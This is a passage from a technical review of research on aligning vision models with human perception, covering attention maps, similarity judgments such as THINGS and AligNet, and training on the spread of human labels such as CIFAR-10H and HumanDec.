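Fine-tuning moved all three measures in the human direction, but closed only about 14% of the gap for living things, 43% for small objects and 10% for spread. The shuffled pairs produced half of the change for living things. Knights reports highly significant increases in attention to living things, but attention to other objects rose by a similar amount, so that test may mostly reflect a shift from the background to objects of every kind.

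The human maps used for training already favour small objects, so a model that copied them closely enough would come to favour small objects too. Imitation could therefore explain the reversed size preference, although Knights argues that imitation alone is an unlikely explanation because the original model favoured large objects.

Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on corrupted ones and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. The data favoured no difference over a difference by factors of 222, 243 and 89 respectively. Knights presents this as alignment without loss of accuracy. However, the training was designed to keep the model's final summary of each image close to the original and never changed the readout, so the preserved accuracy is partly a result of that design. The design also gives reason to doubt that the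 model perceives images differently, because if its final summary of each image is nearly the same as before, its answers should be too, however human its attention map has become. The study did not test whether hiding the newly attended regions affects the answers more than it did before training.

The same approach failed with a ResNet-50, which has no attention weights. Knights used an attribution map instead, and its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights concludes that the method works because the transformer has a separate attention mechanism. But Fel and colleagues raised both a ResNet-50's accuracy and its agreement with marked regions, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure.

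### Attention in models that write captions

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model whose attention falls where people look also resembles human attention in other ways. They trained four captioning models on the same data, pairing a convolutional network or a vision transformer as the encoder with a transformer or an LSTM as the decoder, the part that writes the caption. An LSTM is an older design that carries a running summary from word to word. Eye trackers recorded the gaze of 49 people who viewed 200 images and either described the scene or said what a person in it was paying attention to.

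The researchers correlated each model's attention weights with each person's gaze map, then divided the result by the correlation between different people's gaze maps, which was only about 0.25. Models with LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the correlation between people and those with transformer decoders reached 47–74%, even though the researchers had picked the best-matching of the transformer's 32 sets of attention weights.

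The LSTM models resembled people less in other respects. They spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches in each image, while people concentrated on about 18 to 26. Their attention also changed less between the two tasks than people's did. Transformer decoders' attention was more concentrated than the LSTM models', though still far less concentrated than people's, and it changed more between tasks than people's did.

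An almost uniform map can score well because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches. A map that gives the centre very slightly more weight than the edges ranks the patches much as a human map does. The LSTM models also did better on five other measures, but four of those don't depend on how large the differences in attention are either.

Two simple rules beat all four trained models. A map of where people had looked in the *other* images, which contains no information about the image being tested, reached 94% of the ceiling when people described scenes. An outline of everyone in the picture reached 98% when people judged someone's attention. After the researchers removed the effect of the centre, the leading model's score for describing scenes fell from 89% to 54%. Much of its apparent agreement with people therefore came from favouring the centre, which requires no understanding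 of the picture, though the model still carried some information about individual images.

How well a model matched human gaze also didn't predict how well it matched brain scans. The choice of decoder mattered most for matching gaze, while the choice of encoder mattered most for predicting brain scans. Christian and colleagues use "behavioural alignment" to mean agreement with gaze. They did not compare the models' captions with people's, so it is still unclear whether models with human-like attention also describe images more like people do.

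### Testing whether the map matters

A human-like attribution map is weak evidence that a model perceives images as people do, because training can change the map alone. According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), a model can be altered to give almost any attribution map while its category probabilities stay the same on all the data. Researchers have to change the image to find out whether the highlighted regions determine the model's answers.

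Fel and colleagues showed 199 people grey pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the region that Clicktionary players had marked was visible against a background of noise. The participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal, and the networks classified the same pictures. An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the region than people did to reach a given share of its best accuracy, while the harmonized one was much closer to people. The harmonizer had trained the network to have human-like gradients only on whole photographs, so this result is good evidence that it changed which information the network can use.

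Revealing only one region of a photograph tests whether that region is enough for the network to answer, but not whether the network depends on it when the rest of the photograph is visible. A more direct test of dependence would blank out the marked region in some photographs and an equally large unmarked region in others. If harmonizing makes a network rely on the marked regions, blanking them out should reduce its accuracy more than it did before harmonizing, and blanking out unmarked regions should reduce it less.

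The masking test can also give a high score to a network that works quite unlike a person. The ordinary network closest to people on this test was a BagNet, whose small windows prevent it from detecting how the parts of an object fit together. Across the networks without harmonizing, agreement with ClickMe maps correlated at 0.51 with agreement on the masking test, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. For Clicktionary maps, which determined what was visible in the test, the correlation was only 0.21 and not significant.

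Changing the human maps instead of the images can show whether a benefit comes from the maps' content. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that train question-answering models to be most sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. On a test in which the usual answers differ from those in training, the methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Training on the irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0% and 49.2%. Random regions worked equally well, even when they changed on every pass through the data.

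The human maps therefore contributed almost nothing to the gain. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss term kept the models from fitting the training data too closely, including its usual answers to each type of question. A method that used no maps and penalised every answer on 1% of the training data reached 48.9%. On a test where the usual answers were the same as in training, both map-based methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Fel and colleagues didn't train a network on mismatched maps, so regularisation might also explain part of the harmonizer's gain in accuracy, though it would be a less natural explanation for the masking result.

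Viviano and colleagues found the opposite, a model that became more reliable without a better map. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease. In training, 90% of the sick patients' images were taken from one direction (front to back or back to front), and in the test most were taken from the other. They measured the probability that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary training gave 0.20, so the network had learned to detect the direction of view instead of the disease.

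One method trained the network to represent an image the same way whether or not the area outside the experts' boxes was scrambled. The score rose to 0.68, but the overlap between the gradient map and the boxes fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Another method penalised gradients outside the boxes. It gave the best overlap, 0.17, but scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The datasets were small and the difference between training and test data was extreme, so the mismatch between overlap and score may be milder elsewhere. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a misleading clue need not have its own location. The direction of view changes how the lungs themselves appear, so a network can use it while its gradient map stays entirely inside the region a doctor would examine.

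## Training on human similarity judgments

Researchers can ask people which images are alike and train a model until its representation reflects the answers. These judgments provide information that human attention maps and category labels lack. Attention maps record only which parts of an image matter to people. Category labels don't show how similar two categories are, so ordinary classification training treats mistaking a poodle for a terrier as the same kind of error as mistaking it for a fire engine.

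### Predicting the odd one out

In an odd-one-out judgment, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least with the other two. This identifies the most similar pair without requiring the person to name anything or use a rating scale. The largest collection of these judgments is part of THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The collection contains 4.7 million judgments, which 12,340 people made using one photograph of each kind. These photographs can form about a billion triplets, so the judgments cover fewer than one in 200.

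To predict a choice from a representation, researchers first compute the similarity of each pair. The usual measure is the dot product $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two representations and adds up the results. A softmax over the three similarities then gives the probability that images $i$ and $j$ are the closest pair:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}} .$$

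Suppose a model gives a fox and a cat a similarity of 2, the fox and a starfish 1, and the cat and the starfish 0. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability that the fox and the cat are the closest pair, leaving the starfish as the odd one out, is therefore 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The cat is the odd one out with a probability of 0.24 and the fox with 0.09. Doubling all three similarities would raise the highest probability to 0.87.

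Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's most probable choice matches the person's. Random guessing gives 33.3%. The human ceiling for THINGS is 66.7%, because people often disagree about which of three unrelated objects is the odd one out.

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with people across every pair of images in a set, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 images. Researchers make one table of how similar people find each pair and another of how similar the model's representations are, then compute the rank correlation between the tables. The human data come from ratings or from a task in which people arrange pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together.

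In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Lukas Muttenthaler and four colleagues used both methods to compare many existing networks with people. The training objective and training data substantially affected agreement, but architecture and model size did not. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict agreement. The researchers then used the THINGS judgments to learn a linear transformation of each representation, which reweights and mixes its numbers without changing the network. This improved agreement, especially for models trained on images with text and for a large transformer trained on a much bigger collection of photographs.

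### Why a better fit can damage a model

A linear transformation that fits the judgments as closely as possible can discard information that other tasks need. THINGS triplets consist of randomly chosen objects, so most choices depend on broad distinctions, such as whether something is an animal, a food or a tool. Each kind of object has only one photograph, so no triplet compares two examples of the same kind. A transformation could therefore erase the difference between two breeds of dog and still fit the judgments almost as well.

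*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes this trade-off between agreement with people and usefulness for other tasks. Its solution, the gLocal transform, fits the human judgments while keeping images close to the neighbours they had in the original representation. According to the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the transformed representations agreed better with people and improved performance on several vision tasks.

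A linear transformation can only rearrange what a representation already contains, while fine-tuning the whole network can change more but does more damage. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models directly on THINGS with many different settings. In almost every case, the model became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example each. It also agreed less with the THINGS judgments than a model trained with AligNet, their own less direct method.

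### How AligNet works

AligNet trains one model to imitate human judgments, uses it to label many more images, and trains other models on those labels. The imitator, or teacher, is a large version of SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze it and trained an adapter, which turns each representation $x$ into $Wx + b$. The adapter's training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}_s \,\|\, q_s\big) + \lambda \,\big\lVert W - \bar{w} I \big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

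where $q_s$ contains the teacher's three probabilities for triplet $s$ and $p^{*}_s$ contains the human ones. The second term pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, with $\bar{w}$ as the average of the diagonal of $W$. Multiplying every representation by the same number leaves each image's nearest neighbours unchanged, so this term protects the fine distinctions that SigLIP has already learned. The adapter raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

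The human probabilities are estimates, because each response records only which choice a person made, not how close they came to choosing differently. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to the THINGS judgments. The model gives each object a position on a set of dimensions, with some uncertainty, and uses the positions and their uncertainty to compute how likely people are to make each choice.

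The second step uses ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs. The researchers clustered them according to the teacher's adapted representation, then made ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied three probabilities for every triplet, and no person judged any of the triplets.

In the last step, other models, the students, learn to reproduce these probabilities. This is called distillation. The loss is

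$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_s \,\|\, q_s\big) + \lambda \,\lVert \theta - \theta^{*} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $p_s$ now comes from the teacher, $q_s$ comes from the student, and $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch. The last term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ near their starting values $\theta^{*}$. If the teacher gives the probabilities from the fox example and the student considers all three pairs equally similar, the first term is about 0.27. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The student can match them only by changing its distances, so the training acts on the representation itself and not on a readout.

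### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments called Levels, using ImageNet photographs. It contains judgments from 473 people, and five people judged each triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

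The table gives the share of triplets on which three models of the same size chose the same image as most people. It includes a control in which the students learned from the same SigLIP teacher without the adapter or any human similarity judgments.

| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained transformer, original | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| … after the unadapted teacher | 56.2% | 57.0% | 91.7% |
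| … after AligNet | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2, original | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| … after the unadapted teacher | 49.4% | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| … after AligNet | 68.6% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Small SigLIP, original | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| … after the unadapted teacher | 51.7% | 57.4% | 90.8% |
| … after AligNet | 68.5% | 60.9% | 93.8% |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

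The largest gains were on coarse triplets, where the label-trained transformer had initially scored close to chance. It had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the photographs shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet training, it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

After AligNet training, the models' coarse and boundary scores are higher than the human scores. As with error consistency, this only means that the models match the majority's judgments more closely than a typical person does.

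The models' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three choices, and compared this with how long people took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation was below 0.2 for every original model and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 after AligNet. The models weren't trained on response times, although the teacher's training included estimates of how much people disagree.

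Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model released in 2025, scored 61.3% on coarse triplets without this training, close to the human score. Using more natural training photographs made less of a difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that networks trained on ecoset, which uses everyday categories, mostly did worse on Levels than the same networks trained on ImageNet. By their figures, however, the ecoset version did better in six of the 12 comparisons, even though the test images came from ImageNet.

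### What came from people and what from the teacher

The control shows that the contribution of human similarity judgments depends on the student model. On coarse triplets, the label-trained transformer gained 31.6 points, 20.1 of which came from the unadapted teacher alone, so nearly two-thirds of the gain required no human judgments. The unadapted teacher accounted for less than a quarter of the small SigLIP's gain and made DINOv2 worse, so the improvement in those two models came mostly or entirely from what the adapter had learned from people.

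Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted an adapter to each student's own representation, without a teacher. This raised the small SigLIP to 68.2% on coarse triplets, almost exactly its AligNet score, and DINOv2 to 66.1%. Both models evidently contained the broad distinctions that people use but gave them too little weight. The same procedure raised the label-trained transformer only to 41.0%. Its representation seems to have lacked some of this information in a form that a linear adapter could use, and the teacher's labels on a million photographs supplied it.

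These labels extrapolate far from the human data, in which people had compared photographs of different objects. The teacher's labels for two photographs of the same kind of object therefore had no direct human basis. To check them, the researchers selected pairs within ImageNet categories for which the similarities from AligNet and the control differed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar 200 of these pairs were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that were more similar according to the AligNet model. Its similarities had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, compared with −0.12 for the control, which was not significantly different from zero.

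This is good evidence that the extrapolation captures something people recognise. It also goes beyond a test on more THINGS triplets, because the original judgments included no comparisons of this kind. However, people were told to ignore superficial features, so the result covers only similarity of meaning. Some of the pairs that the control kept apart differed in style, or combined a colour photograph with a black-and-white one. People asked which photographs looked alike might have agreed with the control. AligNet made very little difference on a separate set of ratings of low-level image distortions.

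### Robustness and activity in the visual cortex

AligNet also improved models on tasks that don't involve similarity judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple readout on one labelled example per category, accuracy was higher after AligNet training in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on cat and dog breeds. All the models improved on BREEDS, a benchmark in which a readout trained on some dog breeds, for example, is tested on others. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

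Some kinds of robustness improved, but the SigLIP models became slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on artistic depictions of objects. The researchers see this as consistent with their aim, since clearer concepts don't necessarily help a model recognise an object through noise or in a drawing.

The human judgments explain only part of the improvement from one example, because students of the unadapted teacher gained most of it too. Students of the adapted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a consistent but much smaller advantage. On BREEDS, some students outperformed their teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a sign that the human part of the labels mattered more there. Running the control with the unadapted teacher on BREEDS would test this more directly.

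A model can also agree closely with people without being very capable otherwise. The researchers trained a transformer from random weights only on the teacher's triplets, and it agreed with the THINGS judgments almost as well as the fine-tuned models did. But given one example of each ImageNet category, it classified images correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

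In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested nine AligNet models against human choices and brain recordings. They reduced each model's pattern of similarities to 50 dimensions, then used those dimensions to predict the THINGS judgments. Average accuracy was 0.480 for the original models and 0.579 after AligNet. They also used the dimensions to predict neural activity in two macaques that had viewed THINGS photographs, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.352 to 0.404.

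The improvement on human choices adds little evidence, because the AligNet teacher had learned from THINGS judgments. The neural result is more informative, since AligNet's training used no brain recordings. But Mahner and colleagues compared the AligNet models only with the originals, not with students of the unadapted teacher, so the gain could come from SigLIP's knowledge as well as from human judgments. The study is also only partly independent, because Mahner belongs to the same Berlin research group as several of AligNet's creators.

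### Judging visual likeness instead of meaning

People can judge two pictures of the same thing as similar or different for reasons unrelated to its category. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training models on such judgments. They used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of generated images, each made up of a reference image and two variations that share roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects. People chose the variation more similar to the reference, and the set includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed. Researchers had earlier used NIGHTS to train DreamSim, the similarity model later used in the search for human metamers.

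The loss compares distances directly. If $d_{\text{near}}$ is the distance from the reference to the variation that people chose, and $d_{\text{far}}$ is the distance to the other, then

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{near}})\big) .$$

If the chosen image is at distance 0.20 and the other at 0.30, the difference of 0.10 exceeds the required margin and the loss is zero. If the distances are 0.28 and 0.30, the difference falls short of the margin by 0.03, which is the loss. Once the model ranks the two images correctly by at least the margin, that comparison no longer changes the model. Sundaram and colleagues kept the original weights and trained small added matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation.

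They trained five models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and a combination of three models that DreamSim had also used. The table counts each dataset and measure separately.

| Task | Comparisons in which the trained model did better |
|---|---|
| Counting objects, using the most similar images | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Outlining objects (two models) | 16 of 20 |
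| Estimating depth (two models) | 27 of 36 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

On the garment task, the combined model's first result was correct 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. Training on NIGHTS also helped the models find three similar labelled pictures to show to a vision-language model as examples, even for medical images. But the models got worse at most classification tasks. DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cats and dogs fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. AligNet had improved the same model on the same pictures, although in that test the model had only one example per breed. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on judgments of visual similarity hurts fine-grained classification because animals of different breeds can look very alike.

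Exposure to generated images probably doesn't explain these results. SynCLR had already been trained on generated images, and it changed in much the same way as the other models.

Whether the models got better at counting depended on how researchers measured it. On pictures of simple geometric objects, they first estimated the number of objects in a picture from the most similar pictures in the training set. All six models improved on this test, and DINOv2's average error fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. They also trained a linear readout to classify pictures by their exact number of objects. Five of the six models got worse on this second test, and DINOv2's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.6%.

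Sundaram and colleagues point out that classification accuracy is a poor measure of counting because it treats a near miss like any other error. But the two methods also use the representation differently, since a linear readout can pick out a property that has little effect on the distances. Training on NIGHTS may have made the number of objects affect the distances more without adding information about it. That would change which images the model treats as similar without improving its ability to detect how many objects are present.

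### Does the kind of judgment matter?

To test whether any kind of human judgment would have helped, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training on 13,900 triplets from each of several sources. NIGHTS gave the largest gains in counting, retrieval, outlining objects and estimating depth. THINGS made counting and retrieval worse. Ratings of low-level distortions had little effect on these two tasks, and neither did triplets made from ImageNet labels without similarity judgments. With NIGHTS, garment retrieval improved quickly, then began to decline after about 1,000 training steps but stayed above its starting level.

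The researchers attribute the differences to the kind of similarity that people judged. Counting and depth depend on layout and number, which vary within NIGHTS triplets, whereas THINGS judgments reflect the kinds of objects shown. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in variety. All the THINGS triplets reuse the same 1,854 photographs, while NIGHTS has many more images. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that direct training on THINGS leads to overfitting, so some of the harm may come from repetition rather than the type of judgment. Training on AligNet's triplets in the same experiment would help separate these explanations, because those triplets extend similar judgments to a million photographs.

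Garcia and Isik (2026) studied another kind of similarity, between social scenes, in *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*. They collected more than 49,000 odd-one-out judgments of 250 three-second videos of everyday actions. Existing models predicted these judgments poorly. Garcia and Isik then fine-tuned several models, including CLIP, with an objective that combines the odd-one-out choices with the overall pattern of similarities. After fine-tuning, the models agreed better with people on videos not used in training, and a linear readout recovered social properties such as intimacy more accurately. The models' attention maps also appeared to shift from the background to the people and their actions, but this observation was qualitative.

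These models learned directly from human judgments, without a teacher model to extend those judgments to new material. Their success on new videos suggests that a small set of judgments can be enough within a narrow domain. Garcia and Isik do not report whether the models kept their other abilities, which models trained directly on THINGS had failed to do.

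## Training on human choices, and steering with words

Similarity judgments need an experiment of their own, but the answers people give when they simply name objects also show which things look alike to them. Suppose ten people see a badly blurred photograph of a bear, and six call it a bear, three a dog and one a cat. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. Its loss is $-\log p(\text{bear})$, which keeps falling until the model is certain. Human-choice training uses all ten answers:

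$$-0.6\log p(\text{bear}) - 0.3\log p(\text{dog}) - 0.1\log p(\text{cat}).$$

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. If a model gives the bear 0.98 and the other two animals 0.01 each, its loss is 0.02 against the correct label but 1.85 against the human answers. If it gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the losses are 0.51 and 0.90. Human-choice training therefore penalises certainty where people disagree and teaches the model which mistakes people tend to make.

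### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, and named the dataset CIFAR-10H. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about them more than they would about sharp photographs.

The researchers trained eight convolutional network designs on either the correct labels or the human answers. With human answers, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical ones, such as zebras that counted as horses. Networks trained on human answers were also much less confident when they were wrong.

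Any training that discourages certainty might have done the same. To test this, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks on several kinds of target and measured their loss against human answers to new images. VGG's loss was 0.54 after training on correct labels, 0.42 after training on the average human answers for each category, and 0.34 after training on the human answers for each image, so the answers to individual images evidently helped beyond the category averages.

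Their evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations is weaker. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0% after training on correct labels and to 1% after training on human answers. The loss rose more slowly after training on human answers, but a less confident network has a lower loss on its errors even if it is no more robust.

Human answers can also help just by correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from the benefit of training on the spread of people's answers. They had 480 people relabel handwritten digits, then trained small networks on either the majority answer or the full spread. Both targets favour the same digit, so any difference between the networks must come from the spread. Training on the spread raised accuracy a little, but it mainly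 brought the networks' probabilities closer to people's on difficult digits and made results more consistent between training runs. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives examples of the same contrast, where training on single labels produced one confident answer although people had disagreed.

### HumanDec: the same experiment and a new one

These studies mostly tested models on answers collected in the same way as the training answers. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) also tested models on a separate experiment. The study used two small general vision-language models, Qwen3.5-4B and LFM2.5-VL-3B, and paired each with a decision model, a version that developers had trained further to choose from a list of options and give each a probability. The decision models were Intern-Decision-4B for Qwen and d1-3B for LFM.

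The training answers came from the model-vs-human benchmark. Hou held out one type of image at a time (blurred images, noisy images or sketches) and trained on the other 16 datasets, leaving out any picture made from the same original as a test image. Each model learned from either human choices or correct labels, with three training runs for each held-out type. This gave 36 comparisons between the two.

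The second test was ImageNet16H, in which 145 people sorted altered versions of 1,200 photographs into the same 16 categories. Hou removed photographs that the models had been trained on.

The main measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which scores the probability that a model gave to each answer people actually chose:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,i} \log p(r_{si} \mid x_i),$$

where $r_{si}$ is person $s$'s answer to image $x_i$ and $N$ is the number of answers. Lower is better. If someone calls the bear a dog, that answer contributes 1.20 when the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.3, and 4.61 when it gave 0.01. Hou first adjusted every model's temperature, a single number that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme, to fit human answers on validation images. Models trained on correct labels therefore don't lose merely because they are overconfident.

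The table counts a comparison as clear if the 95% interval for the difference in NLL excludes zero.

| Test | Human-choice training better | No clear difference | Correct-label training better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out distortions, original experiment | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| ImageNet16H | 0 | 7 | 29 |

The 36 comparisons share images and participants, so they are not independent, but the reversal is too consistent to be an accident of one model or training run.

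Hou also measured agreement on the specific wrong answer, which error consistency doesn't measure. This is the share of people's wrong answers that matched the model's most probable category. On this measure, human-choice training did better even on ImageNet16H, by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points depending on the held-out distortion. In the original experiment, it gained 5.4 points on blurred images and 4.5 on noisy ones. Its 2.0-point gain on sketches could be due to chance.

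A model that is always right scores zero on this measure, so a model can score higher by making more mistakes on hard images. Human-choice training lowered accuracy in 22 of the 36 comparisons in the original experiment. A stricter analysis considers only how a model divides its probability among the wrong categories. In this analysis, human-choice training was clearly better in 5 of 36 comparisons on ImageNet16H, or 16 under a different rule for when to stop training. The models probably learned something about which errors people make, but the advantage in the new experiment is small.

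### Why the overall gain did not carry over

For a single image, the expected NLL splits into two parts:

$$\big[-a\log b - (1-a)\log(1-b)\big] \;+\; (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde h, \tilde p).$$

Here $a$ is the share of people who are right and $b$ is the model's probability for the correct category. The distributions $\tilde h$ and $\tilde p$ are the human and model answers rescaled to cover only the wrong categories, and CE is the cross-entropy between them. The first part depends on how often people are right, and the second on which wrong answers they give. For the blurred bear, $a$ is 0.6, and $\tilde h$ is 0.75 for dog and 0.25 for cat.

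In the original experiment, human-choice training improved the second part in all 36 comparisons, but on ImageNet16H it made the first part worse in 32. The models had learned how often people fail in the original experiment, and their estimate was wrong for ImageNet16H. A likely reason is that people were right about 63–65% of the time on the training images but 78% of the time on ImageNet16H. Consistent with this, on the images that everyone had recognised, correct-label training was clearly better in 23 comparisons and human-choice training was clearly better in three.

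Hou used a fifth of the ImageNet16H photographs to refit each model's temperature and its bias toward each category. This correction improved all the models, but those trained on human choices remained clearly worse in 35 of 36 comparisons. The same correction applies to every image, so it can't undo what a model has wrongly learned about a particular kind of distortion.

Training on human answers helped when the answers came from ImageNet16H itself. In one run, Qwen3.5-4B had an NLL of 1.17 on new photographs before training, 0.99 after training on correct labels and 0.90 after training on human choices. Accuracy was 81% after either kind of training. Training on human choices was clearly better in 10 of 12 such comparisons. The difficulty is therefore in transferring from one experiment to another, since the images, participants and procedure all differ.

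An unmodified OpenCLIP predicted people on ImageNet16H clearly better than the models trained on human choices from the original experiment in 29 of 36 comparisons. With blurred input, it did worse than those models in all 36. Blurring the input brings OpenCLIP closer to people on one benchmark but can evidently make it a worse predictor of them on another.

### What the human answers added

The gain in the original experiment might have come from softer targets or from general knowledge of which categories people confuse. To test this, Hou trained Qwen3.5-4B and Intern-Decision on three other kinds of target. Shuffled targets gave each image the human answers to another image with the same category and distortion. Class averages gave every image in a category the same answers. The third kind came from models trained on correct labels.

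| Alternative target | Original experiment: image's own answers better / worse | ImageNet16H: image's own answers better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human answers | 18 / 0 | 2 / 9 |
| Class averages | 17 / 0 | 0 / 18 |
| Predictions of other models | 18 / 0 | 0 / 14 |

Each cell summarizes 18 comparisons, and any not counted there showed no clear difference. In the original experiment, people's answers to an image contained information that its category and distortion did not. In the new experiment, class averages were the better target every time. The training images had fewer than five answers each on average, compared with 51 in CIFAR-10H, so averaging may have helped by removing noise. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same noisy answers were the better target in the original experiment.

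Hou also showed the model a different picture at test time, with the same category and distortion, but scored it against people's answers to the first picture. This reduced the advantage of human-choice training in all 36 comparisons in the original experiment, so the advantage depended on what was in the individual picture.

Before training on human choices, the decision models predicted people's ImageNet16H answers better than their general counterparts did in all six comparisons. The training reduced or reversed this lead in 16 of 18 comparisons. Without visual input, Intern-Decision still led Qwen3.5-4B on all three held-out distortions, but d1's lead was no longer clear. Part of Intern-Decision's apparent skill at predicting people's answers therefore came from a preference for certain responses.

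### What could change with a frozen encoder

In the main runs, Hou froze the vision encoder and the connector and trained only small matrices added to the language model. Each picture therefore produced the same representation before and after training. Training could change how the language model used that representation or which answers it tended to give, but it could not restore details the encoder had discarded. Since the gain depended on the individual picture, the frozen representation must already have contained some of the information that predicts people's mistakes.

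Hou then repeated some runs with a trainable encoder, holding out the blurred images. Training the encoder on human choices made predictions clearly worse in four of eight comparisons on the blurred images and in five of eight on ImageNet16H, and clearly better in none. Training it on correct labels was also mostly harmful, so the human answers were not the cause. Hou tried only one learning rate for the encoder and one random seed, so a gentler method might still help.

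### Judging whether a tower will fall

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, had earlier found that gains from training on human judgments can transfer, at least for one question. They used 10,000 computer-generated pictures of towers of two to four blocks to train Qwen2-VL to judge whether each tower would fall. They trained one version on the correct answers and another on a single person's answer to each picture, which was correct 63.5% of the time.

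They then compared both versions with people on new computer-generated towers and on photographs of real towers. They also compared them on a different question, which was whether any other blocks in a pictured pyramid would fall if the red one were not there.

| Cohen's kappa with people | New generated towers | Real towers | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the truth | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
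| Trained on human answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

When there are only two possible answers, two observers who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so kappa here reflects agreement on specific errors. The gain remained when the pictures looked very different but disappeared when the question changed, even though the pyramids looked much like the training pictures. The model seems to have learned to answer one question more as humans do, rather than to understand blocks more as humans do. Training adjusted both the encoder and the language model, so the study can't show which of them accounts for the change.

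The successful transfer to real towers is compatible with Hou's result, because kappa doesn't measure confidence and so could miss much of the error that raised NLL on ImageNet16H.

### Changing the question instead of the model

Rewording the question can also change a vision-language model's answer, without any training. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested how far wording alone can shift shape bias on cue-conflict images. With the neutral question "Which option best describes the image?", most of the models they tested had a shape bias between 53% and 74%.

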